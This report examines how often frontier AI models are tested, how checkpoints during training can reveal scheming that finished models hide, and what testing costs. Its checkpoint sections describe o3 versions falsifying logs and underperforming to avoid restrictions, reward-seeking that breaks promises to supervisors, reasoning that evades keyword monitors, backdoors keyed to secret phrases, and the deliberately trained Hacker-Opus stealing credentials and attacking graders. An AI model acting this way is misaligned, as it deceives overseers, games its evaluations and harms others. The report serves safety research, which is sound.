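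Epoch AI, a research group, tracks progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174, 67 days after OpenAI released the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra. At the average rate, the record would have risen by about 2.6 points in that time. One jump is weak evidence that progress is speeding up, since a company can release many months of work at once, but companies still have to deal with sudden jumps between checks as well as steady progress.

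Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) provides better evidence of a change of pace. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted later results. The index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks all showed clear acceleration; the fourth measure did not. The best description was two separate straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

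The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had the least early data. Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate because several curves fitted about equally well. This uncertainty affects a forecast of next year much more than a forecast of next month, which is a reason to keep the intervals between checks short even if the average pace seems manageable.

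### How well anyone knows the current level

The growth rate is better known than any particular model's time horizon. METR's original analysis treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known, although some of those times come from a few attempts or an educated guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) includes this uncertainty, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 1.2 doublings. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

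Assuming an error of one doubling, as in the first example, is therefore optimistic. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its upper end is about two and a half doublings above the central estimate. A company that allowed for an error that large would have almost no time before its next check, even at one doubling every four months. For GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success instead of failure changed the estimate by more than four and a half doublings, which is larger than the whole margin in the example.

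Sometimes the tests give no upper limit on a model's abilities. This happened when METR ran its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5. METR then used other evidence, including trends across earlier models and some information from Anthropic, to conclude that the model was roughly on trend. It thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This approach is sensible, but it makes the check depend on the assumption of steady growth that it should be testing.

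Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection. No measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does, so it isn't clear what "three doublings away" means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

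The formula can still work without a perfect scale of intelligence, as long as growth is predictable on whatever scale the company uses, from its current models up to the threshold. Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling outside the flat stretch, and current models are well past 30 minutes. But there could be another flat stretch among tasks that take weeks, and models would cross it much faster than the trend predicts. The company also has to know where on the scale the danger begins, which it can't determine from a general index.

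### From no successes to twelve out of twelve

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber ranges give the clearest recent example of capability growth that did not look smooth. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of them, a small and weakly defended network called The Last Ones. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, ending with Zero Energy. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run of Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed (an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the 12th), and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

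GPT-5.6 Sol was already taking part in OpenAI's cyber tests in July, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A quarterly check could easily have fallen just before the change, with the next one due only after the release. The result also surprised the institute, which had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

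Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also stresses that a setup error gave the model a head start. The head start is another reason not to expect the same success rate against a real company, but it matters less when comparing the models if GPT-5.6 Sol had it too. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since 12 successes in 12 runs put the true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence.

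The model may still have improved steadily despite the jump, because an attack like this has many steps and the test counts only complete success. Suppose an attack has ten steps and allows no second try at any of them. A model that completes each step 70% of the time will finish about 3% of its attacks. At 90% per step it will finish 35%, and at 98% it will finish 82%, almost thirty times as many as at 70%.

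The danger is still real, since a criminal also has to complete every step. But evaluators might see the jump coming if they record how far the failed runs got. A model that fails at the last step scores zero, just like one that fails at the first step, but it is much closer to the threshold. A perfect score is just as uninformative, because it doesn't show how much harder a network the model could have broken into.

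Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a formal model of what happens when tests have gaps like this. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and give each part of the scale a detection rate, *k*, which is high where evaluators have many good tests. The evaluators' estimate is the most severe danger that any test has found. Once models have moved *d* units past the threshold, the chance that nobody has yet detected the crossing is:

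chance of a miss = exp(−*k* × *d*)

In one of their examples, the danger threshold is 5 on a scale that ends at 10. If the detection rate is 0.5 at every level, the chance of never detecting the crossing is just under 10%. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built the harder tests, that chance rises to about 40%. When the rate is the same at every level and danger rises by one unit per period, quadrupling the rate cuts the expected delay before detection from one and a half periods to half a period.

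These numbers are only illustrative, and the paper's formulas measure delay without prescribing a best interval between tests. But the formulas do explain why testing more often can help less than expected. In the paper's model, repeating an unchanged set of tests adds information only when a more capable AI system can pass tests that earlier systems failed. Without such tests, monthly checks will miss the danger just as yearly checks would. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. Zero Energy was a test for more severe dangers in July but had become too easy by September.

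The paper's model is optimistic in that it assumes tests never raise a false alarm and leaves out AI systems that deliberately underperform. Bova and colleagues also warn that a dangerous ability could grow slowly at first and then steeply, even while general ability improves at a constant rate. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem in its August 2026 Risk Report, which lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of the company's argument about misalignment.

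A company can allow for sudden change by subtracting an expected jump, *j*, from the margin:

*T* < (*m* − *e* − *j*) ÷ *g* − *r*

A jump of one doubling shortens the six-month interval in the first example to two months. Choosing the jump size, *j*, is mostly guesswork, though, and a large enough jump leaves no interval. In that case, the better protection is to test each new model before giving it more freedom, as supporters of stage checks want.

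### Calendar, compute and events

Because the growth rate can change without warning, it matters what can trigger an early check. Suppose the company in the first example expects ability to double every four months and schedules its next check in six months, but ability starts doubling every two months instead. A model then reaches the threshold after four months, four months before the new safeguards are ready. If the company schedules checks only by date, it won't find out until the check two months later.

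A trigger based on raw training compute would start the check early if the company had sped up by training with more computing power, but not if it had found better methods. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives good reason to think that better methods are now the usual cause. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms account for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

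*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's framework, which uses the same threshold and screens any model that took more than 10^26 operations to pretrain. Had Anthropic relied on this trigger, it could have missed most of its own models in 2026. Microsoft recognises that the link between compute and performance is imperfect, and it also screens any model it expects to be at the frontier. It repeats the screening at least every six months to catch improvements made after pretraining.

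The fourfold trigger in Anthropic's old policy was based on effective compute, which adjusts for better methods, but a company needs test results to estimate that adjustment. Epoch AI, for example, estimates gains in software efficiency by comparing its capability scores for models with the compute used to train them, a method that works well only in retrospect.

Developers could also use pretraining loss to decide when to test. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as the model improves, whether through more compute or better methods. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but objects that pretraining loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning.

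Kaplan's published figures, as tabulated in oaoage's Japanese summary *Anthropic の研究* (2026), suggest that a model's loss is an unreliable guide to its capabilities. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o1 had about the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher, which would be roughly a year of progress at the recent pace of Epoch AI's similar index. A company that had tested GPT-4o and used only loss to decide when to test again would have seen no reason to test o1. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

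Kaplan also objects that, under such a limit, companies could change the loss figure by adjusting how they train or evaluate a model, and might put more of their effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Measuring ability directly also makes the timing less sensitive to a change of pace. Suppose the company runs a quick automated test every week and starts a full check once ability has risen by *x* doublings since the last one. The trigger is safe if:

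*x* < *m* − *e* − *g* × *r*

In the first example, the trigger *x* must be below 1.5 doublings at the slower growth rate and below 1 at the faster rate, so a trigger of 0.75 doublings would be safe at both. The growth rate now matters only because the model's ability keeps rising while the company responds.

It is hard to find a quick test that tracks the danger. According to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's general index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The commentary suggests that Anthropic built the model for internal research and neglected its general skills. Under a trigger based on the general index, Model 2 might have counted as a minor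 update, although automated research is one of the main dangers Anthropic wants to detect.

Microsoft's combination therefore seems better than any single trigger. Quick tests of the relevant skills can catch most accelerations, a large increase in compute is still a good reason to test, and a calendar limits how long a change can go undetected if both fail. The combination would be stronger if the calendar interval shortened whenever the measured pace rose. A company could set the interval with the formula above, using its most recent estimate of *g*.

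### From July's models to November's decision

Even a well-timed check is of limited use if the response takes too long. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a good case, because the dates are public:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | The date whose models the report assesses | 0 |
| 14 August | The report is public | 30 |
| 20 October | METR publishes its review of the section on misalignment | 97 |
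| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the section on automated research | 113 |
| 10 November | Anthropic declares its threshold for AI-accelerated research met | 118 |

In August Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, which it defined as twice the pace of progress before AI assistance. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products, and that Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks. The blog post *AI hallucinating misleading information* notes that the report's data showed capabilities growing faster than linearly. The formula gives the shortest interval between checks when a company is, like Anthropic, close to a threshold, unsure of its position and speeding up.

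The first review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A judgment based on limited capabilities becomes less reliable as models improve, and Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 by the time the review appeared.

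In its second review, METR concluded that the July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended securities filing. The timing suggests a connection, but Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress. Its threshold applies if the acceleration is either observed or expected. The case therefore shows that outsiders waited almost four months for a clear public answer about models that were in use in July, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic took 118 days to notice that a model had crossed the threshold.

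METR's spring review also came out when Anthropic already had a much stronger model than those the review covered. Published on 8 May, it examined the February report's section on automated research, which argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models was low. Anthropic's staff had been using the stronger model, Mythos Preview, since February, and the company had announced it a month before the review.

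Anthropic's staff had the private evidence all along and could strengthen safeguards without waiting for METR, so the company's response time may be much shorter than 118 days. But if regulators or the public had to act on the outside reviews, *r* would be about 3.9 months. With the margin and error from the first example, the longest safe interval would then be about four months if ability doubled every four months, and about four days if it doubled every two months.

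## What training checkpoints show that the finished model may not

Testing more often gives a developer more current results, and testing the checkpoints saved during training can also show how the model came to behave as it does. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argues that outsiders should study this history, because a finished model could hide a danger that an earlier checkpoint would have shown.

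The danger is scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them. The post is mainly about models whose goals stay fairly stable across tasks and are ambitious enough to lead to loss of control. Nobody had yet seen such a model emerge outside experiments, so the argument relies on a forecast of how one would develop.

### How a warning sign could disappear

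According to Apollo Research, a schemer escapes detection in its final version only if it times its misbehavior well enough to do nothing blatant while oversight works, and people can't follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances.

A model would probably need practice to meet both conditions. Apollo Research thinks scheming would most plausibly arise through reinforcement learning on long tasks. Suppose a model has acquired a goal of its own, and pursuing it openly would score badly on some of those tasks. The model works out that it should behave well for now to protect the goal. This earns a high score, so training strengthens the strategy. At first the strategy is new and difficult, so the model has to work through it in its written reasoning, where a monitor could read it.

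Further training could remove evidence that was visible at an earlier checkpoint. A model that gets a low score for misbehaving may learn to be more careful about when it misbehaves instead of learning to stop. Developers often penalise long reasoning, which could lead the model to leave out a strategy it no longer needs to spell out. Training the model to sound helpful and harmless can change the wording of its reasoning, even if nobody scores the reasoning directly. Staff who find alarming reasoning may also add training examples with nicer-looking reasoning, which could change what the model writes without changing its goal.

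The post's author is uncertain about this. In the longer version from Apollo Research, the author estimates a chance of above roughly 50% that scheming would be detectable at some point after pretraining and much harder to detect at the end. The author is more confident that behaviour would become more cautious than that reasoning would become harder to read. If scheming were invisible from the start, testing checkpoints would not help. If researchers learned to detect it reliably from a model's internal workings, they could examine the finished model instead. Apollo plans to carry out these assessments, so it has an interest in persuading companies to allow them.

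### Tests, data and decisions

A training-run assessment can look at the checkpoints, at what went into training them, or at the choices staff made along the way:

| Kind of assessment | What evaluators examine | What they could learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | The behaviour and reasoning of several versions | When a tendency appeared or disappeared | A model may behave differently in tests than in training |
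| Data inspections | Training examples, tasks, scoring programs and records of the model's attempts | Whether training rewarded the behaviour | This is some of a company's most closely guarded material |
| Process reviews | A log of the problems staff noticed and the changes they made | How much effort went into removing visible signs | Nobody knows how much of this is too much |

Checkpoint tests are the easiest to start because an outside evaluator can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run on its checkpoints and get the transcripts back. Apollo Research thinks developers should try this right away, although evaluators learn more if they can query the checkpoints themselves and follow up on surprising answers.

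Tests can't settle whether a model that pretends to be well behaved in an artificial test also did so during training, but inspecting the training data can. If it did, and scored well, training was teaching it to scheme. A developer can fix this fairly easily if the cause is one faulty dataset, but a weak pressure spread across hundreds of tasks is much harder to remove.

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a technical report on a model trained by reinforcement learning, illustrates what such an inspection might find. The developers checked their training tasks in advance, then kept auditing them during the run and merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks. One collection revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another let the model find the correct answer in a software project's history. A model that used these leaks would score well by cheating. A test of the finished model might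 reveal the cheating, but the audit shows where the model could have learned to do it.

When staff notice alarming reasoning in a model and correct it, each correction may be sensible. But if they repeat this until the reasoning no longer looks alarming, they may end up selecting a model that merely appears safe, whether or not the underlying problem is gone. Process reviews address this problem, since an outsider who sees only the final result can't tell whether it followed one correction or fifteen.

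Developers already do some of this work themselves. The "training monitoring" section of Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview covers the training tasks, the training data and the risk of "Goodharting", where a measure becomes unreliable because people have optimised for it. Apollo Research wants outsiders involved because a company has little commercial reason to look for a problem that customers can't see.

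Data inspections could also uncover deliberate tampering. A developer might train a model to favour a particular client, or to underperform on AI research unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Evaluators testing the finished model would have to guess the phrase, but the training data would contain it. This use of inspections doesn't require a theory of how scheming develops, but it does require the developer to hand over all the data, which a developer with something to hide might not do.

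### OpenAI's o3 before its safety training

The best public evidence from a real training run concerns OpenAI's o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines checkpoints from a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers stating that the model might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over this stage. On tests of its abilities, the share stayed at zero. OpenAI had not trained the model on alignment tests.

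The researchers also measured "metagaming", a broader category that includes any reasoning about how the task is scored or monitored, beyond what the scenario mentions. Metagaming rose on both kinds of test. It also rose in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so the model was not doing it merely because it was writing more.

In another test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. Over the course of training, the model talked about the evaluation more and more. This increase did not appear when the researchers said instead that scoring below the threshold would block deployment, which gave the model no reason to underperform.

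The late checkpoint's reasoning was also harder to read. It used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was judging it, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these only through extensive manual review. A monitor that searched for words like "test" and "grader" would have missed much of this reasoning.

These results support the first half of Apollo's argument, that relevant evidence can be visible during training. The second half is that the evidence may be gone by the end. For this, the useful comparison is between the late checkpoint and the o3 that OpenAI released after further training, including safety training:

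| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid penalties | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid a restriction | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | — | — |

Apollo would expect the result in the first row from a model that had learned to hide, but successful safety training would produce the same result. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which had happened. In the second row, the problem was worse in the released model, so an evaluator who tested only the checkpoint would have underestimated it. The comparison is a good reason to test both versions, but it is weak evidence that the released model was concealing anything.

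The signs also grew stronger throughout the capability stage, whereas Apollo's account suggests that a model should eventually stop writing out a familiar strategy in its reasoning. That might take longer, or need a more capable model. Apollo Research reports that GPT-5.6 mentioned evaluations less often than GPT-5.5 in its tests for covert behaviour, perhaps because recognising a test had become too easy to need discussion. But these are two models, so the comparison can't show what happened within one training run.

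Greater awareness of being tested does not necessarily mean more misbehaviour. In one of the o3 tests, the model came to reason more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed. In one study, models' saying that they were being tested had little effect on how they behaved on benchmarks, while in another it made a model refuse more often. A rise in awareness is therefore a reason for evaluators to investigate and to give less weight to good results on alignment tests.

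### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

A model can act on a belief without mentioning it, so its written reasoning is an unreliable guide. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures "reward-seeking" without relying on what the model writes. Reward-seeking is how far a model does what it thinks its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards. The grader usually rewards what the developer wants, so a reward-seeker and a well-aligned model usually behave identically.

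To separate them, the researchers made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure was then:

grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of that style when users prefer it

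A large, positive gap means the model follows the grader. The researchers used opposing preferences because a model that learned only about the grader's preferences might reasonably assume that users shared them.

They applied this to four checkpoints from the same o3 capability stage. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models' choices favored the grader more strongly as training went on. This trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests and uncertain on the other two. The models' choices in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

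Højmark and colleagues then tried something with higher stakes. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The new documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
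|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the earlier one's on what it believed the grader wanted, so the 9% alone could make it look like the more honest of the two. The same pattern appeared in a second test, about falsifying records. This is better evidence than voiced awareness, because the experiment changed the belief and measured the effect on behaviour.

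The method also gave sensible results on models with known faults. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for an open model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks, compared with 33 for the original model.

Still, the o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Training on false documents may change a model in unintended ways, and a small gap may only mean that the model didn't absorb the documents. All four checkpoints also predate safety training, so the study doesn't show whether the tendency survived into the released o3. Apollo staff co-wrote the study, so it isn't fully independent support for Apollo's proposal.

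### The model that looked aligned until it had a score to chase

Anthropic researchers created the problem on purpose by training a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew a model could exploit. They consider the result, called Hacker-Opus, a plausible stand-in for what ordinary training might have produced if Anthropic had put much less effort into preventing cheating.

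After learning to cheat, Hacker-Opus did worse things in simulations of recent security incidents. In a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, it stole credentials, moved through the company's cluster of machines, looked for the answer key on Hugging Face and tried to take over the grader. In another version, it saw notes from an earlier agent that had decided on ethical grounds not to upload a malicious dataset to Hugging Face. Hacker-Opus confirmed that the site appeared real and attacked it anyway.

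The model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or no way to score well by misbehaving. The researchers concluded that its problem was very hard to see in ordinary behavioural tests. The checkpoint they started from made no unauthorised attacks in any simulation. Comparing the two versions therefore shows that this training introduced the behaviour, which testing only the finished model could not have established.

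The Hacker-Opus case strongly supports examining the training process, since an inspector who found 80 exploitable environments would have had good reason to worry. It gives weaker support to the idea that finished models hide their faults. Hacker-Opus wrote openly about wanting a high score and attacked whenever a simulation offered one, so it met neither of Apollo's conditions. The researchers also found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or pursue rewards beyond the current task. Ordinary tests missed the problem because they did not include the right situation, so running them on more checkpoints would not have found it either.

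### Reading a result about ability

Checkpoint results mean different things for dangerous capabilities than for tendencies. Training usually adds ability, so an early checkpoint tends to understate what the finished model can do. Evaluators therefore learn little if a checkpoint can't carry out an attack, but if it can, the finished model very probably can too, and the checkpoint itself is already worth stealing.

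Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that the finished model will have a dangerous ability. An early checkpoint has a 40% chance of showing the ability if the finished model will have it, and a 2% chance of giving a misleading positive result if it won't. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises the estimate from 30% to about 90%, while a negative one lowers it only to about 21%. The numbers are invented, but the asymmetry is realistic for checkpoints from well before the end of training.

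Safety training can hide a model's abilities by teaching it to refuse requests that would reveal them. Developers therefore often test a version from before that training. Apollo Research counts this as a training-run assessment that is already standard practice.

A bad tendency at an early checkpoint is weaker evidence about the finished model, since later training may remove it. If an early version often uses slurs and thorough tests show that the released one doesn't, the earlier behavior hardly matters. It becomes important when the finished model might be able to hide the tendency from those tests.

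Testing a model while it is still weak can also make the evaluation safer. A capable model can do harm while it is being tested, as the break-ins during cyber tests showed. If a model's bad tendencies appear before its most dangerous abilities, evaluators can find them at a checkpoint that is still safe to test.

### What system cards report

According to Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the company evaluates several snapshots (checkpoints) of a model. It bases its conclusions about catastrophic risk on the versions it might release and on trends during training. Unless otherwise noted, though, the results in the card come from the final snapshot, so readers mostly can't see how results changed during training.

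Snapshots differ most clearly in their awareness of graders. As Højmark and colleagues summarise the cards, early snapshots of Opus 4.8 speculated in writing about what a grader might check and adjusted their work accordingly. Monitoring of the model's internal activity also showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, reasoning about graders that the model did not write out increased during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training scores fell.

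This shows that reasoning about graders can increase without appearing in the text, which supports the part of Apollo's argument that the o3 study left open. The same internal measurements can be made on the finished model, which suggests a partial remedy.

The June 2026 card shows how the choice of snapshot can affect a close decision about dangerous capabilities. For expert red-teaming and for trials of how much the model helps people plan biological and chemical attacks, Anthropic used an earlier version of Claude Mythos 5 that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It expected the final model to have broadly similar abilities but did not compare the two directly.

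A separate exercise used the final version of Mythos 5 to help defend crops from an engineered disease. Teams of general biologists competed against teams that included plant-disease specialists, and all the teams had the model. Two of the three general teams beat every specialist team. Anthropic called this its strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might be able to replace rare experts. Anthropic still concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

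When a decision is that close, a modest difference between snapshots could change it. Repeating the human trials on the final version would take a lot of work, but a company could run the same automated tests on the earlier snapshot and the final version and publish both sets of scores. If the final version did clearly better, the earlier trials would no longer be reliable evidence of its capabilities.

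### Choosing which checkpoints to test

A developer may save far more checkpoints than anyone can test thoroughly. The simplest rule is to space the tests evenly through the run, which requires no theory about where problems will appear. Its weakness is that a warning sign may come and go between two tests. If the sign lasts for a period *w*, the tests are a longer period *s* apart, and a test on an affected checkpoint detects it with probability *d*, then:

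chance of catching the sign = *d* × *w* ÷ *s*

Suppose a sign lasts for 4% of the training run, and a test run while it is present detects it 90% of the time. Testing every 10% of the run would catch the sign 36% of the time, and testing every 5% would catch it 72% of the time.

Another rule is to test after each phase of training, because a new phase can reverse the effect of the last one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Bharadwaj and Kirk on OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish its checkpoints. According to that summary, the model almost never voiced awareness of being tested during pretraining. It did so much more after training on example answers, less after training on preferences between answers, and more again after reinforcement learning. Someone who tested only after the preference training would have missed the higher rates in the phases just before and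 after it.

Developers can also use an automatic score that takes little compute to decide which checkpoints to examine. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a model on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks after teaching it about ways to cheat. The model learned to cheat, and this led to worse behaviour, such as pretending to be aligned and cooperating with malicious actors. A program can count cheating throughout training, and developers can save a checkpoint and examine it closely when the count suddenly rises.

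The grader gap might also serve as a warning, as Højmark and colleagues suggest, though nobody has yet validated it for that purpose. The full coding-style measurement needed 36 separately trained copies of each checkpoint, or 144 for the four, so it seems better suited to close examination than to constant monitoring.

Scores that are easy to collect can also miss the most important cases. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), a model trained to scheme voiced awareness of being tested in at most 1% of episodes on one benchmark, compared with 6% to 23% for the ordinary models. A developer that tracked only this score might have concluded that the scheming model was the safest.

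The best approach is probably to test at the end of every phase, add a test whenever a score that is easy to compute jumps, and set a maximum gap between tests so that long phases don't go unchecked. For dangerous capabilities, most of the effort should go to late checkpoints, including a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. The last checkpoint before staff start using the model deserves particular attention, since people will soon rely on it.

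If a developer keeps its checkpoints, evaluators can use them to find where a bad tendency appeared. They take one checkpoint without the tendency and a later one with it, test the version halfway between, and keep halving the gap. With 64 intervals between saved versions, six tests are enough to find the neighbouring pair between which the tendency appeared, provided that it appeared once and stayed. Apollo Research proposes starting data inspections from such a pair, because evaluators then need to see only the training data used between the two checkpoints.

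## What frequent testing costs companies and evaluators

A developer that tests after every training phase, and again whenever a score jumps, runs many more tests than one that tests only before release. The added cost depends mostly on which tests the developer repeats. Some automated tests cost less than a dollar, while a laboratory trial with human volunteers can cost almost $2 million.

### Computing and staff time

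*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's website, collects prices for putting one model through a whole benchmark:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles requests from airline customers | $0.31 to $180 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces the results of 45 papers | $2 to $510 |
| GAIA | Works through general assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
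| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicates 20 research papers from scratch | About $9,500 |

The price of running these benchmarks depends on the model, the software that runs it as an agent, and how long it is allowed to work. Most of them measure ordinary skills, but tests of hacking or automated research also have an agent take many steps on a computer, so their costs vary for the same reasons.

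Running a benchmark once is often not enough. In one customer-service test, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight attempts. Running nine models through nine benchmarks once for one public leaderboard cost about $40,000, and eight runs of each would cost about $320,000.

Developers can save money on older question-and-answer benchmarks by using a small sample of the questions. Researchers cut the computing for one large set by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the largest reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. The reduction may be smaller for safety testing, because a developer needs to know how close a model is to a threshold, which a correct ranking doesn't show.

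Limiting computing to save money can also make a test misleading. AISI published results in March 2026 suggesting that tests with modest computing limits understate what models can do on cyber tasks. Stopping the agent early costs less but gives a weaker lower bound on the model's ability.

Testing every checkpoint multiplies all these costs. Pythia, a family of 16 small open models, has 154 published checkpoints per model, and running a standard set of tests on all 2,464 could cost more than pretraining did. The problem is much smaller for frontier models, which, according to the Hugging Face article, cost $50 million to $100 million to train.

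In agent tests, staff work often takes longer than the computer runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that one measurement needs about 1,000 runs. In theory these take a day, but in practice the measurement takes at least one to two weeks because staff have to set up access, find the tools that suit the model, restart failed runs and check suspicious successes for cheating. METR has too few people to measure every notable model, and in mid-2026 it had no published time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

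Government testers have limited capacity too. The UK institute tested 30 models in two years, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). One company sending it a checkpoint every week would exceed that number in seven months, though each test could be much lighter. The American government added to its own testers' workload in May 2026 by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

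### Studies with people

The best public figures for a human study come from a trial by Active Site, a research non-profit. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt basic molecular biology. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed all three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

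One study cost $1.9 million and needed four people's dedicated attention for more than a year, according to an organiser's account published by METR (2026). The organiser considers staff a bigger obstacle than money. Even a small pilot can take months to plan and run, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes one at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

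Despite all this effort, the result was rather imprecise. So few people finished all three tasks that one or two lucky participants could change it, and Active Site estimates that AI multiplied an average novice's chance of success by between 0.69 and 2.4. Participants also didn't get access to GPT-5 until day 28 of 39, or to Claude Opus 4.1 until day 35, so the study provides little evidence about either model.

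The organiser therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year, outside the release schedule, to check whether cheaper benchmarks still reliably indicate what people can do. Most of the cost is fixed, so one trial can cover several companies' models at little extra expense. Testing outside the release schedule works only when a company can still strengthen its safeguards after a bad result, so it does not suit models with published weights.

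### Which tests hold up a release

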